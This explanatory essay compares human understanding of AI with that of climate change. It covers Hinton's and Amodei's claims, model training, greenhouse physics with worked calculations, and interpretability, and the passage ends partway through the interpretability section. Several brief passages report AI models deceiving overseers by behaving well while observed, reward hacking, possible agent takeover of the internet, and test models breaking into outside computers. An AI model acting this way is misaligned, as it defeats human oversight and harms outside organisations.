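# Human understanding of and control over AI, compared with climate change and earlier technologies

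## The claim and the premises it rests on

Many AI researchers argue that artificial intelligence is a different kind of danger from climate change. They say that scientists know what causes global warming and what would stop it, but that nobody can explain in detail how AI systems work, and that people are losing control of them. Some add that this has never happened before, because the makers of earlier machines knew how their machines worked. These claims draw on climate science, computer science and the history of technology, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

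The best-known version comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, the layered programs behind today's AI. In a Reuters interview on 5 May 2023, days after announcing that he had left Google, Hinton said it is easy to recommend a course of action for climate change, because if "you just stop burning carbon", things will eventually be all right, but for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do".

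Hinton was comparing the urgency of the two risks and their remedies, not their size. He called climate change a huge risk too, and said only that AI "might end up being more urgent". Fortune's report of the interview went further than Hinton had in its headline, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023). Hinton had also considered a halt to AI development, the obvious counterpart of ceasing to burn carbon. That spring thousands of people, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful systems. Hinton shared their worry but called the pause "utterly unrealistic". According to Daniel, he told CNN that China would not stop if the United States did. He therefore judged a halt to AI by whether anyone would carry it out, a test he had not applied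 to a halt to burning carbon, which he judged by whether it would work.

The claim about earlier technologies usually goes back to Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the AI system Claude, wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work. He thought they were right to be alarmed, and called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He wanted to win support for interpretability, which is research into what goes on inside these systems, and he expected it to produce a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years. He did not survey earlier technologies to back up the word "unprecedented". In a footnote he acknowledged that people understand many other things only in outline, and listed economies, snowflakes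 and the development of the human brain, none of which is a designed machine.

### The comparison in 2026, and its older roots

The comparison returned to the news in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. According to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press report, Amodei then warned that within six months to a year a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to carry out a task. Sam Altman, the head of rival company OpenAI, agreed that development should go more slowly than it could.

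Within days, writers were comparing this to climate change. Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won't*, made the fullest version of the popular argument. Hopkins wrote that people know how emissions cause warming and know that clean electricity, electric transport and a price on pollution would stop it. He blamed their failure to do these things on a lack of will, but saw the problem with AI as a lack of knowledge. As evidence he cited Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and Hubinger had said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. Hopkins conceded that warming is measured, whereas an AI catastrophe is a forecast, made mostly by people who work in the industry. He concluded that AI was the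 more immediate threat, but declined to call it the bigger one.

Others drew different lessons from comparing AI with climate change. *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation*, by the climate campaigner Bill McKibben (2026), noted that the leaders of the AI industry had asked for a slower pace, and that nothing like this had happened in forty years of the climate fight. In Switzerland, Toggweiler's *Die Fehler beim Klimawandel dürfen wir bei der KI nicht wiederholen* (2026) warned against repeating with AI the delay over climate change, where researchers have been raising the alarm for 75 years while people have hindered their own response. By October the comparison was familiar enough for a general newspaper feature, The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026), which introduced the two as frightening, human-caused dangers.

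Other writers rejected the claim. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball complained that the industry had been allowed to set the terms of the debate. He reported with some dismay that Hinton, asked on British television about Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a decade, had called it "not unreasonable". A month later, in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, the six philosophers and computer scientists Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) argued that nobody has grounds to expect artificial general intelligence soon, meaning AI that matches people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. They consider climate change the threat to humanity's existence and think the race to build such an AI makes it worse.

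The fear itself is much older. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), best known for asking whether machines can think, ends by discussing machines that learn from a teacher, as a child does. The British mathematician Alan Turing wrote there that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine, but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. In a 1951 talk, he said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". He referred his audience to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a people who have banned most machinery out of the same fear.

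Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, added in 1960 that a machine may act so fast that the people in charge understand what it is doing only when it is too late to step in. He concluded that they had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it is the one they want. ABC7 summarizes this as a warning that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that humans could not stop them. That describes Wiener's fear fairly but leaves out his reason for it, the speed of the machines.

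### How training makes an AI model

Turing's learning machine was a thought experiment. Its present-day counterpart is the AI model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training rather than written by a person. In Amodei's example of ordinary software, a delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. An AI model's behaviour can't be explained in that way by code a programmer wrote.

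The models behind chatbots start with random weights, and their first output is gibberish. Training then repeats a short cycle. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. The program then computes an error, usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually follows. If the text is "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. With a probability of 0.9, the error would be about 0.1, and with a probability of 1, it would be zero.

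Next the program adjusts the weights. For each one it works out how much the error would change if that weight were very slightly larger, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that makes the error smaller:

new weight = old weight − (step size × rate at which the error changes with that weight)

That rate is hard to find for every weight in a network of many layers. The standard method, backpropagation, carries the error backwards from the output through the layers. Hinton and two colleagues described it in a well-known 1986 paper. After adjusting the weights, the program repeats the process with another stretch of text, until it has worked through trillions of words. Nobody ever enters the fact that Paris is a city. If the finished weights somehow contain that fact, it is because containing it made the error smaller.

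A model that can only continue a text makes a poor assistant, so developers also train it by reward. They give the model tasks and score its whole answers or, for an agent, the result of a whole series of actions. The score may come from a person, another AI model, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can differ from what the developers want. Hattiangadi and colleagues use the common term "reward hacking" for cases where a system performs its task in a way its designers did not intend, and they point out that it occurs even in robot vacuum cleaners.

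This procedure is why developers say that they grow their models rather than build them. Amodei credits the phrase to Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of interpretability, and compares the process to gardening. A gardener picks the species, supplies water and light, and puts up a trellis, which determines roughly where the plant will grow but not its exact shape. A developer picks the general layout of the network, the broad kind of data and the training procedure, and the working parts then form by themselves. The developer can print out every weight and repeat every multiplication, but the weights are a table of billions of numbers. When the model summarises a financial document, nobody can tell from the table why it chose one word over another or got a figure wrong.

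This condition is usually called opacity, meaning that the makers or users of a system cannot follow its detailed workings. Opacity causes practical problems well short of catastrophe. For instance, some places legally require lenders to explain their mortgage decisions, and Amodei notes that this keeps AI models out of that work. Interpretability researchers have since made parts of some models understandable, though how large those parts are is disputed.

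### A harm beside a tool

The basic mechanism of climate change is easier to explain. Sunlight warms the ground, which gives off the heat as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases absorb part of that radiation and send some of it back down. Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the air, so the surface has to warm before the Earth loses as much energy to space as it receives from the sun.

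The popular comparison of climate change with AI sets a harm beside a tool. Climate change is a side effect of technologies, not a technology itself, and nobody designed it or uses it for anything. People make AI models on purpose because they are useful. The harms people fear from these models are distinct from the models themselves: an attack on computer networks, a weapon obtained by someone who would misuse it, or a loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system.

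Two other comparisons are better matched. The first is between two tools, a coal-fired power station and an AI model, and the engineer plainly knows more about the boiler than the developer knows about the weights. The second is between two harms, global warming and a loss of control over AI. This comparison depends on knowing how the harm comes about, and an engineer could know everything about boilers without having heard of the greenhouse effect. A power station damages the climate while working exactly as designed, whereas a loss of control would come about through the model's own behaviour. How the tool works and what causes the harm are therefore much more closely related for AI, which is probably why people so easily move from "nobody knows how it works" to "nobody knows what to do about it".

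AI also contributes to climate change through the electricity it uses. Hopkins cites International Energy Agency projections that data centres' electricity use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to around 950 in 2030, about 3 per cent of world demand. Data centres produce roughly 0.5 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions, a share that might reach 1 per cent. Hopkins considers this a real but secondary problem. Hattiangadi and colleagues give it far more weight, since they expect fossil fuels to supply most of the extra energy and fear that the race for more powerful AI could bring irreversible climate change nearer. These emissions warm the planet like any others, whether or not anyone can interpret the AI's weights.

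### Four senses of "understand"

Hinton and Amodei describe different gaps in what people know about AI. Hinton does not know what action to recommend, and Amodei cannot explain what happens inside the machine. The word "understand" covers both and at least two other things, and much of the disagreement over the comparison comes from people switching between these meanings without saying so.

Understanding of principle means knowing the general laws or procedure by which a system comes to behave as it does. For example, parents know that a child learns to speak by hearing people talk, and they can act on this very successfully without knowing anything about what changes in the child's brain.

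Understanding a mechanism means knowing which internal parts and steps produce a given behaviour. When a bicycle chain slips under hard pedalling, a mechanic can trace the force from the pedals through the chain to the rear wheel and identify the worn links.

A person has predictive understanding of a system if they can say in advance what it will do and roughly how far off their prediction may be. A commuter who has taken the same bus for years knows the ride takes 25 minutes, give or take five, without needing a theory of traffic.

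The last kind, understanding of remedy, means knowing an action that would be enough to stop a harm. For example, a householder with water coming through the ceiling can know that turning off the main tap will stop it without knowing which pipe has burst. The definition doesn't cover whether the householder can reach the tap or is willing to turn it off.

As the examples suggest, a person can understand something in any one of these senses without the others. Turing's teacher knows the principle, because the teaching method is the teacher's own, and can make some predictions, but understands almost nothing of the mechanism. Developers of AI models are in much the same position, since they know every formula in the training procedure. Amodei worries that the senses may depend on one another in this case. He argues that because developers cannot see a model's mechanisms, they cannot meaningfully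 predict whether it will do harmful things that nobody intended, and so they struggle to rule such things out. Observing the model's behavior does not fully make up for this if the fault is deceit, because a deceitful system would behave well while observed. He likens relying on such observation to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

### The argument in numbered form

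Nobody quoted so far states the whole argument in order. Assembled from what they do say, it runs as follows.

1. Scientists understand the causes of climate change well enough to name a remedy.
2. Nobody understands AI models in this way.
3. The makers of earlier technologies understood what they had made.
4. People's control over AI is weak, and it is declining.
5. Therefore AI is a different danger from climate change and from earlier technologies, and in some respects a harder one.

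Premise 1 is only that the causal chain from carbon dioxide to warming is well established and that breaking it would be a sufficient remedy. It does not require anyone to forecast the temperature of a given town in 2080, or even to know exactly how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause.

Premise 2 is harder to interpret because of the words "in this way". If it is read in Hinton's sense, it means that no one can name an action that would make AI safe. It could also mean, following Amodei, that no one can explain a model's behaviour from its parts, but this kind of knowledge is much more demanding than what climate scientists are said to have in premise 1. The premise would be false if it meant that developers don't understand even the principle, because they know the training procedure so completely.

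The third premise concerns the comparison with earlier technologies, not the one with climate change. It covers all of history, so a single technology that people used widely before they understood it would count against the strict version, and historians have possible examples. Amodei's word "essentially" leaves some room for exceptions.

Premise 4 is about power, while the first three are about knowledge, so it needs its own evidence. In 2026 its defenders mostly cite the July disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that models under test had broken into the computers of outside organisations. Hattiangadi and colleagues hold OpenAI fully responsible for its case, saying it had removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks with too little supervision. The premise also depends on what counts as control and on whether the incidents reflect a trend or only a few bad weeks.

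The conclusion also depends on a premise that speakers rarely state, which is that a lack of understanding makes a danger harder to deal with. Amodei tries to supply this premise with his reasoning about prediction. Someone who thinks people can control a thing without understanding how it works could accept premises 2 and 3 but consider them irrelevant.

The conclusion is modest, since "harder" does not mean larger or more likely, and "in some respects" allows for others in which AI is the easier case. Hopkins writes, for example, that stopping climate change takes the cooperation of eight billion people and every government, while slowing AI takes agreement among a few thousand people in roughly five companies. Hattiangadi and colleagues would reject even this modest conclusion. They argue that because no one knows how to build an artificial general intelligence, no one has grounds for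 expecting it soon, and a sensible estimate of the chance that it destroys humanity should be minuscule. Hinton and Amodei also reason from what people do not know about AI, but they conclude that there is cause for alarm.

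## How well the causes of climate change are understood

The first premise is that scientists know why the planet is warming and what would stop it. The core of the explanation dates from the nineteenth century, and a reader can check much of it with a calculator.

### From carbon dioxide to warming

Nitrogen and oxygen make up about 99 per cent of dry air and let the Earth's infrared radiation through. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation with a wavelength of about 15 micrometres, near the middle of the range the Earth emits, because its molecule bends back and forth at a matching rate. The gas absorbs and re-emits this radiation at every height, so the part that escapes to space comes from high up, where the air is thin. Adding carbon dioxide raises that height to where the air is colder and radiates less, so the surface has to warm to restore the Earth's energy balance.

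Instruments have recorded greenhouse gases trapping more heat. In 2001, John Harries and colleagues compared satellite measurements from 1970 and 1997 and found that less infrared was reaching space at the wavelengths that carbon dioxide and methane absorb. In 2015, Daniel Feldman and colleagues reported that more infrared was reaching the ground at sites in Oklahoma and Alaska, and attributed the increase to carbon dioxide.

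Climate scientists call the change in the energy balance a radiative forcing and express it in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. In 1998 Gunnar Myhre and colleagues published a simplified formula for carbon dioxide:

forcing = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

Here C₀ is the starting concentration, C is the later one, and ln is the natural logarithm. Before industry the air held about 280 parts per million. The newest annual mean comes from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency: WMO's *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026) gives 426.8 parts per million for 2025. The forcing is therefore

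5.35 × ln(426.8 / 280) = 5.35 × 0.4215 ≈ 2.26 watts per square metre

That is about 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The relationship is logarithmic because the air is already almost opaque at the centre of the 15-micrometre band, so extra carbon dioxide absorbs mainly at the band's edges. Each doubling of the concentration therefore adds the same amount of heating, 5.35 × ln 2, or 3.7 watts per square metre.

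The fuller calculation gives only a slightly different figure for the forcing from carbon dioxide, 2.37 watts per square metre, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026). This annual report updates the figures of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, whose last full assessment of the physics dates from 2021. Part of the difference comes from the starting concentration of carbon dioxide used in the simple formula. The Norwegian research institute NILU uses about 278 parts per million in *international state of the climate report confirms several climate records in 2025* (2026), and with that concentration the simple formula gives 2.29.

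Forster and colleagues estimate that methane adds another 0.57 watts, nitrous oxide 0.23, and gases such as refrigerants 0.41. Aerosols, which are fine particles from smoke and sulphur pollution, have a cooling effect because they reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. The best estimate of this effect is −0.96 watts, with a range of −0.40 to −1.58. The long-term change in the sun contributes 0.01.

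How much warming follows from a given forcing depends on feedbacks, which are changes caused by warming that themselves add to it or reduce it. A surface 1 °C warmer sends about 3.2 watts more per square metre to space. The IPCC puts the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide at 3.9 watts, so if nothing else changed, the planet would warm by 3.9 / 3.2, or 1.2 °C. But warmer air holds about 7 per cent more water vapour per degree, and water vapour is a greenhouse gas. Melting snow and ice uncover darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Clouds both reflect sunlight and trap heat, and on balance their response to warming seems to add to it. For each degree of warming, the IPCC's best estimates of these effects are 1.30 watts for water vapour (together with changes in how temperature falls with height), 0.35 for snow and ice, and 0.42 for clouds. The extra heat that escapes is smaller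 by those amounts:

3.9 / (3.22 − 1.30 − 0.35 − 0.42) ≈ 3.4 °C

The eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is called climate sensitivity. The IPCC's overall best estimate is 3 °C, based on evidence that includes measured warming and ancient climates.

### From tonnes to degrees

Scientists can estimate warming directly from emissions, because the warming caused by carbon dioxide is nearly proportional to the total amount people have ever emitted. This is partly luck, since it depends on effects that roughly cancel. Warming rises with the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, so each extra tonne has a weaker effect than the one before. But as emissions mount, the land and ocean also take up a smaller share of the carbon, and the ocean absorbs heat more slowly.

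The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes from 1850 to 2019, by its count, and Forster and colleagues add approximately 250 billion for 2020 to 2025. The total of 2,640 billion tonnes gives

2.64 × 0.45 ≈ 1.2 °C, with a range of 0.7 to 1.7 °C

Measured warming in 2025 was somewhat higher, at 1.39 ± 0.13 °C above the 1850–1900 average according to Forster and colleagues, and 1.43 ± 0.13 °C according to WMO's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026). A difference is expected because the calculation includes only carbon dioxide. The long-lived greenhouse gases together would have warmed the planet by more than 1.6 °C by 2025, but other human influences, mainly aerosols, have offset part of that warming.

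The match is reassuring but a weak test, because the IPCC used past warming to estimate the 0.45. A better test is whether scientists predicted the warming before it happened.

### Predictions made in advance

The Irish physicist John Tyndall showed in 1859 that carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb infrared. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, who wanted to explain the ice ages, calculated by hand how changes in carbon dioxide would affect temperature. He estimated that a doubling would cause 5 to 6 °C of warming, including the water vapour feedback. Four years later Knut Ångström shone infrared through a tube of carbon dioxide, found that varying the amount of gas made little difference, and concluded that the effect was already saturated. Many scientists believed him for decades. He was wrong because he treated the atmosphere as a single slab, whereas the warming depends on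 the height from which radiation escapes to space.

In 1967, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald modelled a single column of air on a computer. Their model included convection, the rising of warm air that carries heat upwards. When they held the amount of water vapour fixed, doubling carbon dioxide warmed the surface by 1.3 °C. When they let the vapour increase with temperature, as it does in nature, the warming was 2.4 °C. They also found that the stratosphere, the layer that begins some 10 to 15 kilometres up, would cool.

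In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences asked a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney to check such results. The panel looked for an overlooked effect that would make the warming negligible and found none. It estimated a sensitivity of 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. The panel made this prediction when the thermometer record showed little clear sign of greenhouse warming.

In 2020, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later observations. Ten agreed. Some of the others had the physics about right but assumed the wrong emissions. A 1988 model, for example, assumed more methane and refrigerant gases than people went on to release. When the group compared the warming per unit of forcing instead, 14 of the 17 agreed. Although this correction was made after the event, it is reasonable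 because climate models are meant to predict how the climate responds to emissions, not the treaties and recessions that affect how much people emit.

Warming has also stayed within the range of more recent projections, though towards the upper end. For a mid-range emissions scenario, the IPCC projected warming of 0.16 to 0.36 °C per decade early this century. Forster and colleagues found that 2016–2025 was 0.32 °C warmer than the decade before.

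### Ruling out other causes

A correct forecast of warming could still be a coincidence if something other than the assumed cause had warmed the planet. Scientists can divide observed warming among its causes, which is called attribution, because different causes leave different patterns, or fingerprints.

Manabe and Wetherald found the best-known difference between the effects of a brighter sun and those of extra carbon dioxide. A brighter sun would warm the atmosphere from top to bottom, while extra carbon dioxide warms the surface but cools the stratosphere, because the air there is thin and the added gas mainly helps it radiate heat to space. Satellites and weather balloons show that the stratosphere has cooled. Ozone loss caused much of the cooling in the lower stratosphere, so the upper stratosphere, where carbon dioxide is the main cause, gives clearer evidence.

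The ocean has taken up about 91 per cent of the excess heat. If it were warming the air, as it could for a few years, it should be losing heat. Chemists can also tell where the added carbon comes from. Fossil fuels are so old that their radioactive carbon has decayed, so burning them lowered the share of radioactive carbon in the air, until nuclear tests obscured the trend in the 1950s.

To put numbers on the causes, researchers fit the patterns to the temperature record:

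observed change = a × (greenhouse gas pattern) + b × (pattern of other human influences) + c × (pattern of sun and volcanoes) + natural variation

The fit finds the values of a, b and c that best match the observations. If a is close to zero, greenhouse gases did not cause the warming, and if it is close to 1, they had about the effect that the physics predicts. Forster and colleagues combine three statistical methods of this general kind. For 2016–2025 they attribute 1.24 °C of warming to people, with a likely range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C, compared with an observed 1.26 °C. The methods agree less well on the recent rate of warming, for which the central estimate is 0.27 °C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4 °C. The range is wide partly because one method gives a faster rate than the other two, as some natural variation remains in its estimate.

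Scientists agree to an unusual degree about the cause of climate change. In 2013, John Cook and colleagues examined nearly 12,000 abstracts and found that 97 per cent of those that took a position on the cause of warming attributed it to people. Critics pointed out that about two-thirds took no position. In 2021, Mark Lynas and colleagues reported that only four of a sample of 3,000 papers published since 2012 were sceptical. Krista Myers and colleagues surveyed scientists directly the same year. Of 2,780 Earth scientists, 91 per cent said that the planet is warming mostly because of human activity, as did 99 per cent of the 153 who specialised most in climate. All three studies measured agreement only about the cause, and the same scientists disagree about how sensitive the climate is.

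### Clouds, thresholds and a record that surprised people

Charney's range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C for the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2 lasted for most of forty years. In 2021 the IPCC narrowed it to a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. For the same emissions, eventual warming could still be more than 50% greater at the top of the likely range than at the bottom.

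Most of this uncertainty comes from clouds. The IPCC's range for the cloud feedback runs from −0.10 to +0.94 watts per degree. If the rest of the calculation above is unchanged, the lower figure gives a sensitivity of 2.3 °C and the upper figure gives more than 6 °C. The uncertainty is greater on the high side because the calculation divides by 3.22 minus the feedbacks, so each extra tenth of a watt raises the sensitivity more as the feedbacks approach 3.22. Evidence from past climates makes the highest values unlikely. Clouds are hard to study because low ones mostly cool the planet while high thin ones mostly warm it, and because they depend on droplets and air currents far too small for a global model to simulate directly.

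Tipping points, the thresholds beyond which part of the climate system goes on changing by itself, are even harder to predict. For example, as an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air and melts faster. In 2022, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated that the threshold for the Greenland ice sheet is about 1.5 °C of warming, but could be anywhere from 0.8 to 3 °C. For the collapse of the Atlantic current that carries warm water north, their range was 1.4 to 8 °C. Scientists know that these thresholds probably exist, but with ranges this wide, they have little idea when the world will cross them.

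The record warmth of 2023 and 2024 tested climate scientists' understanding, and they did not do especially well. In 2024 the world was 1.51 °C warmer than in 1850–1900, about 0.15 °C more than Forster and colleagues estimate people caused. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* attributes the difference to El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years, and to unusually warm water in the North Atlantic. But the heat in 2023 came well before El Niño peaked, and in *The first month above 2C*, Hausfather (2026) still describes that year's heat as hard to explain fully.

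Much of the research since then has concerned clouds. Helge Goessling and colleagues reported in 2025 that the Earth had been reflecting unusually little sunlight, largely because there were fewer low clouds, and that this could account for about 0.2 °C of the warmth in 2023. A 2026 study cited by Forster and colleagues also found that a decline in low clouds had added to the Earth's surplus of energy. One possible cause of the decline is cleaner shipping. Sulphur particles brighten clouds, and new fuel rules cut ships' sulphur dioxide emissions from 10.4 million tonnes in 2019 to 2.0 million in 2020. Other possible causes are natural variation and the cloud feedback. The feedback would be worse news, because it would mean that climate sensitivity is higher.

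Forster and colleagues estimate that falling sulphur emissions of all kinds added about 0.1 watts per square metre from 2020 to 2025. By the feedback arithmetic above, that would eventually warm the planet by less than 0.1 °C, too little to explain the record alone. In 2025, James Hansen, who made the 1988 projection, and his colleagues argued that cleaner shipping alone had added about five times as much, and that climate sensitivity is near 4.5 °C. This is a minority view, but nobody has measured aerosol forcing well enough to dismiss it.

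The energy surplus is also growing faster than scientists expected. In *State of the climate*, Hausfather (2026) puts it at about 0.5 watts per square metre for the 2000s and 1.25 for the past decade. Satellite measurements show it rising by 0.44 watts per square metre per decade since 2001, while ocean heat measurements show 0.30. Forster and colleagues say the jump in 2023 and 2024 is still under investigation.

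November 2026 was also unexpectedly hot. NPR's *'Crazy' November record heat hit levels not expected until the 2030s* (2026), an Associated Press report, gave the month's average as 2.05 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, the first above 2 °C. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, had looked up when 45 climate models first reached such a month, and the midpoint was 2034. The eight-year gap corresponds to only about 0.2 °C of warming at the present rate, and the models are not meant to predict the year in which a strong El Niño will occur. Hausfather could explain this record more easily than 2023's. The month was about 0.6 °C above the long-term trend, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 °C at the height of earlier large El Niños, but this El Niño is probably the strongest that instruments have recorded.

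Global temperature measurements are accurate to about a tenth of a degree. For January to September 2026, WMO's *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning* (2026) reports 1.47 °C of warming and Hausfather reports 1.45 °C. Groups that keep such records agree on the warming since 1900 but can disagree about which year was the hottest. In early November, the chance that 2026 would be hotter than 2024 ranged from under 20 per cent in one dataset to 97 per cent in another.

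### Models that nobody can take apart

The large computer models that produce detailed projections are opaque in their own way. They divide the air and ocean into boxes, often about 100 kilometres wide, and calculate how heat, water and momentum move between them. Clouds are smaller than the boxes, so programmers represent them with approximate rules and adjust the rules' settings until the whole model behaves realistically.

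The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that nobody can properly analyse a climate model part by part. A model is divided into modules for clouds, sea ice and so on, but the modules influence one another at every step of a run, and modellers tune one to make up for faults in another. Later programmers then build on those adjustments. If the finished model gets rainfall wrong, scientists cannot trace the error to one part of the code, because the part that looks wrong may be compensating for a fault elsewhere. It is just as hard to credit one part when the model gets something right. Lenhard and Winsberg pointed out that projects comparing models from different laboratories were meant to explain why the models disagree, but have mostly just recorded the disagreements.

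CESM2, a leading American climate model, had a sensitivity above 5 °C, meaning that it predicted more than 5 °C of eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubled. It also simulated a last ice age far colder than the evidence shows, which revealed an error in the model. To find the error, Jiang Zhu and colleagues replaced the model's cloud rules one at a time. They reported in 2022 that the main causes were an unjustified limit on the number of ice crystals in clouds and too long a time step. Correcting both lowered the sensitivity to about 4 °C.

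Unlike the weights of an AI model, each line of a climate model was written by a person, usually for a physical reason that others can look up. More importantly, scientists use climate models to study the climate, but the evidence that carbon dioxide is warming the planet does not depend on the large ones. Manabe and Wetherald modeled only a single column of air, and one of the three attribution methods uses observed temperatures and estimated forcings instead of large models. Without the large models, scientists would lose most of what they can say about rainfall in India in 2070, but they would still know why the planet is warming.

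### Risk and deep uncertainty

In *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Peter Katzenstein (2025) argues that warming and AI each involve both calculable risk and deep uncertainty. He rejects the idea that the climate is a known danger and AI an unknown one. He distinguishes a "small world" of risk, in which people can attach odds to outcomes, from a "large world" of uncertainty, in which they cannot even list the outcomes. American home insurance is one of his examples. Insurers can price the ordinary risk of fire from past claims, but the fires that destroyed parts of Los Angeles in January 2025 raised the question of how anyone could insure homes there.

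Katzenstein finds uncertainty in both physical thresholds and human behaviour. He calls the Thwaites Glacier in Antarctica the largest known unknown, since its disintegration would raise the sea by more than two feet and might destabilise ice that would add several more. He also quotes the climate scientist Kate Marvel, who knows the laws that every air molecule must obey but knows of no equivalent for human beings, and who calls people "the greatest uncertainty in climate change". For AI, he adds that scientific discoveries cannot be known in advance, because people who could predict a future invention in enough detail would have to know how it works, and could then probably build it at once.

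He also draws on Bentley Allan, another political scientist, who traced how climate came to mean a single physical system. In the 1950s and 1960s the US Defense Department wanted to modify the weather and paid for research that treated the atmosphere as a machine. Researchers might otherwise have focused on living things and emphasised thresholds and surprises. If Allan is right, climate science looks orderly partly because researchers began with the parts of the climate that behave predictably.

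All this is a good reason not to treat warming as a solved problem, but it does little to weaken premise 1. Katzenstein's uncertainties concern how bad the effects will be, what people will do, and what would happen if someone tried to cool the planet, for instance by spraying sulphur into the stratosphere. He accepts the scientific consensus on the cause, and writes that disagreement persists over the speed and amount of change but not its reality. Nor does he show that the mixture of risk and uncertainty is the same in both cases, and being able to estimate most risks but not the worst ones is still better than having no past record to estimate from.

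### Where this leaves premise 1

Of the four senses of understanding, understanding of principle is the most complete for climate change. The mechanism is also understood for the main chain of causes, from the bending of greenhouse gas molecules to the warming of the surface, but only partly for clouds, ice sheets and living things. Predictive understanding is good for the planet's average temperature over decades if emissions are given, with a known and fairly large error. It is much weaker for single years, as 2023 showed, and there is hardly any for tipping points.

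The argument about AI depends most on how well people understand the remedy for climate change. The key result is that warming rises almost linearly with the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, so it should stop rising when emissions stop. The IPCC concluded in 2021 that once carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, the further warming they cause over the following decades is likely to be within about 0.3 °C of zero. The ocean and land would slowly absorb carbon dioxide from the air, which would roughly offset the warming still to come as the ocean catches up with past emissions.

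Scientists can also estimate how much more carbon dioxide people can emit before warming reaches a given level. Forster and colleagues calculate that for an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5 °C, the world could emit another 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, or a little over three years' worth at the 2025 rate. Depending on what happens to methane and other pollutants, this estimate could be off by around 200 billion tonnes either way, which is more than the whole amount. It is therefore a poor guide to exactly when warming will pass 1.5 °C, but the uncertainty does not change what people would have to do to limit warming.

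Hinton's remedy, to stop burning carbon, would therefore be enough to stop further warming, with some qualifications. Burning coal and oil also produces sulphur particles that cool the planet but fall out of the air within weeks, so a sudden halt would cause a burst of extra warming unless methane fell as well. The remedy also wouldn't bring the temperature back down. WMO notes that carbon dioxide goes on affecting the climate for decades and even centuries. Hinton's "eventually" would be a very long time for people on low coasts, because the ice caps would continue to melt and the sea to rise long after emissions had ended.

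## How much is understood of what happens inside an AI model

The second premise is that nobody understands AI models in the way scientists understand the climate. This is false if it means understanding the general principles, since developers know the training procedure. Amodei's complaint is about mechanism, the parts and steps that produce a model's answers. Researchers have been looking for these for over a decade, and they have found enough that "nobody knows how it works" is a slight exaggeration.

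### What the weights show

Some scientists think the complaint that AI models are poorly understood is confused. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, call it inappropriate at best to describe neural networks as black boxes. They argue that people designed and built the networks, know what they are for, and know which mathematical function the training asks them to approximate. They add that pendulums and databases also do things nobody can predict, yet experts understand them well enough. They suspect that the talk of mystery helps to sell AI.

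The people who train a model have to know its training objective, as the essay *do we understand how neural networks* points out. They can also repeat every multiplication the model performs, but that only reproduces its answer and doesn't show what method the model used.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which a person can understand an information-processing system: the task it performs, the algorithm it uses, and the physical or numerical details that carry out the algorithm. Guest and colleagues are right about the task and the details. Training determines the algorithm but produces no description of it.

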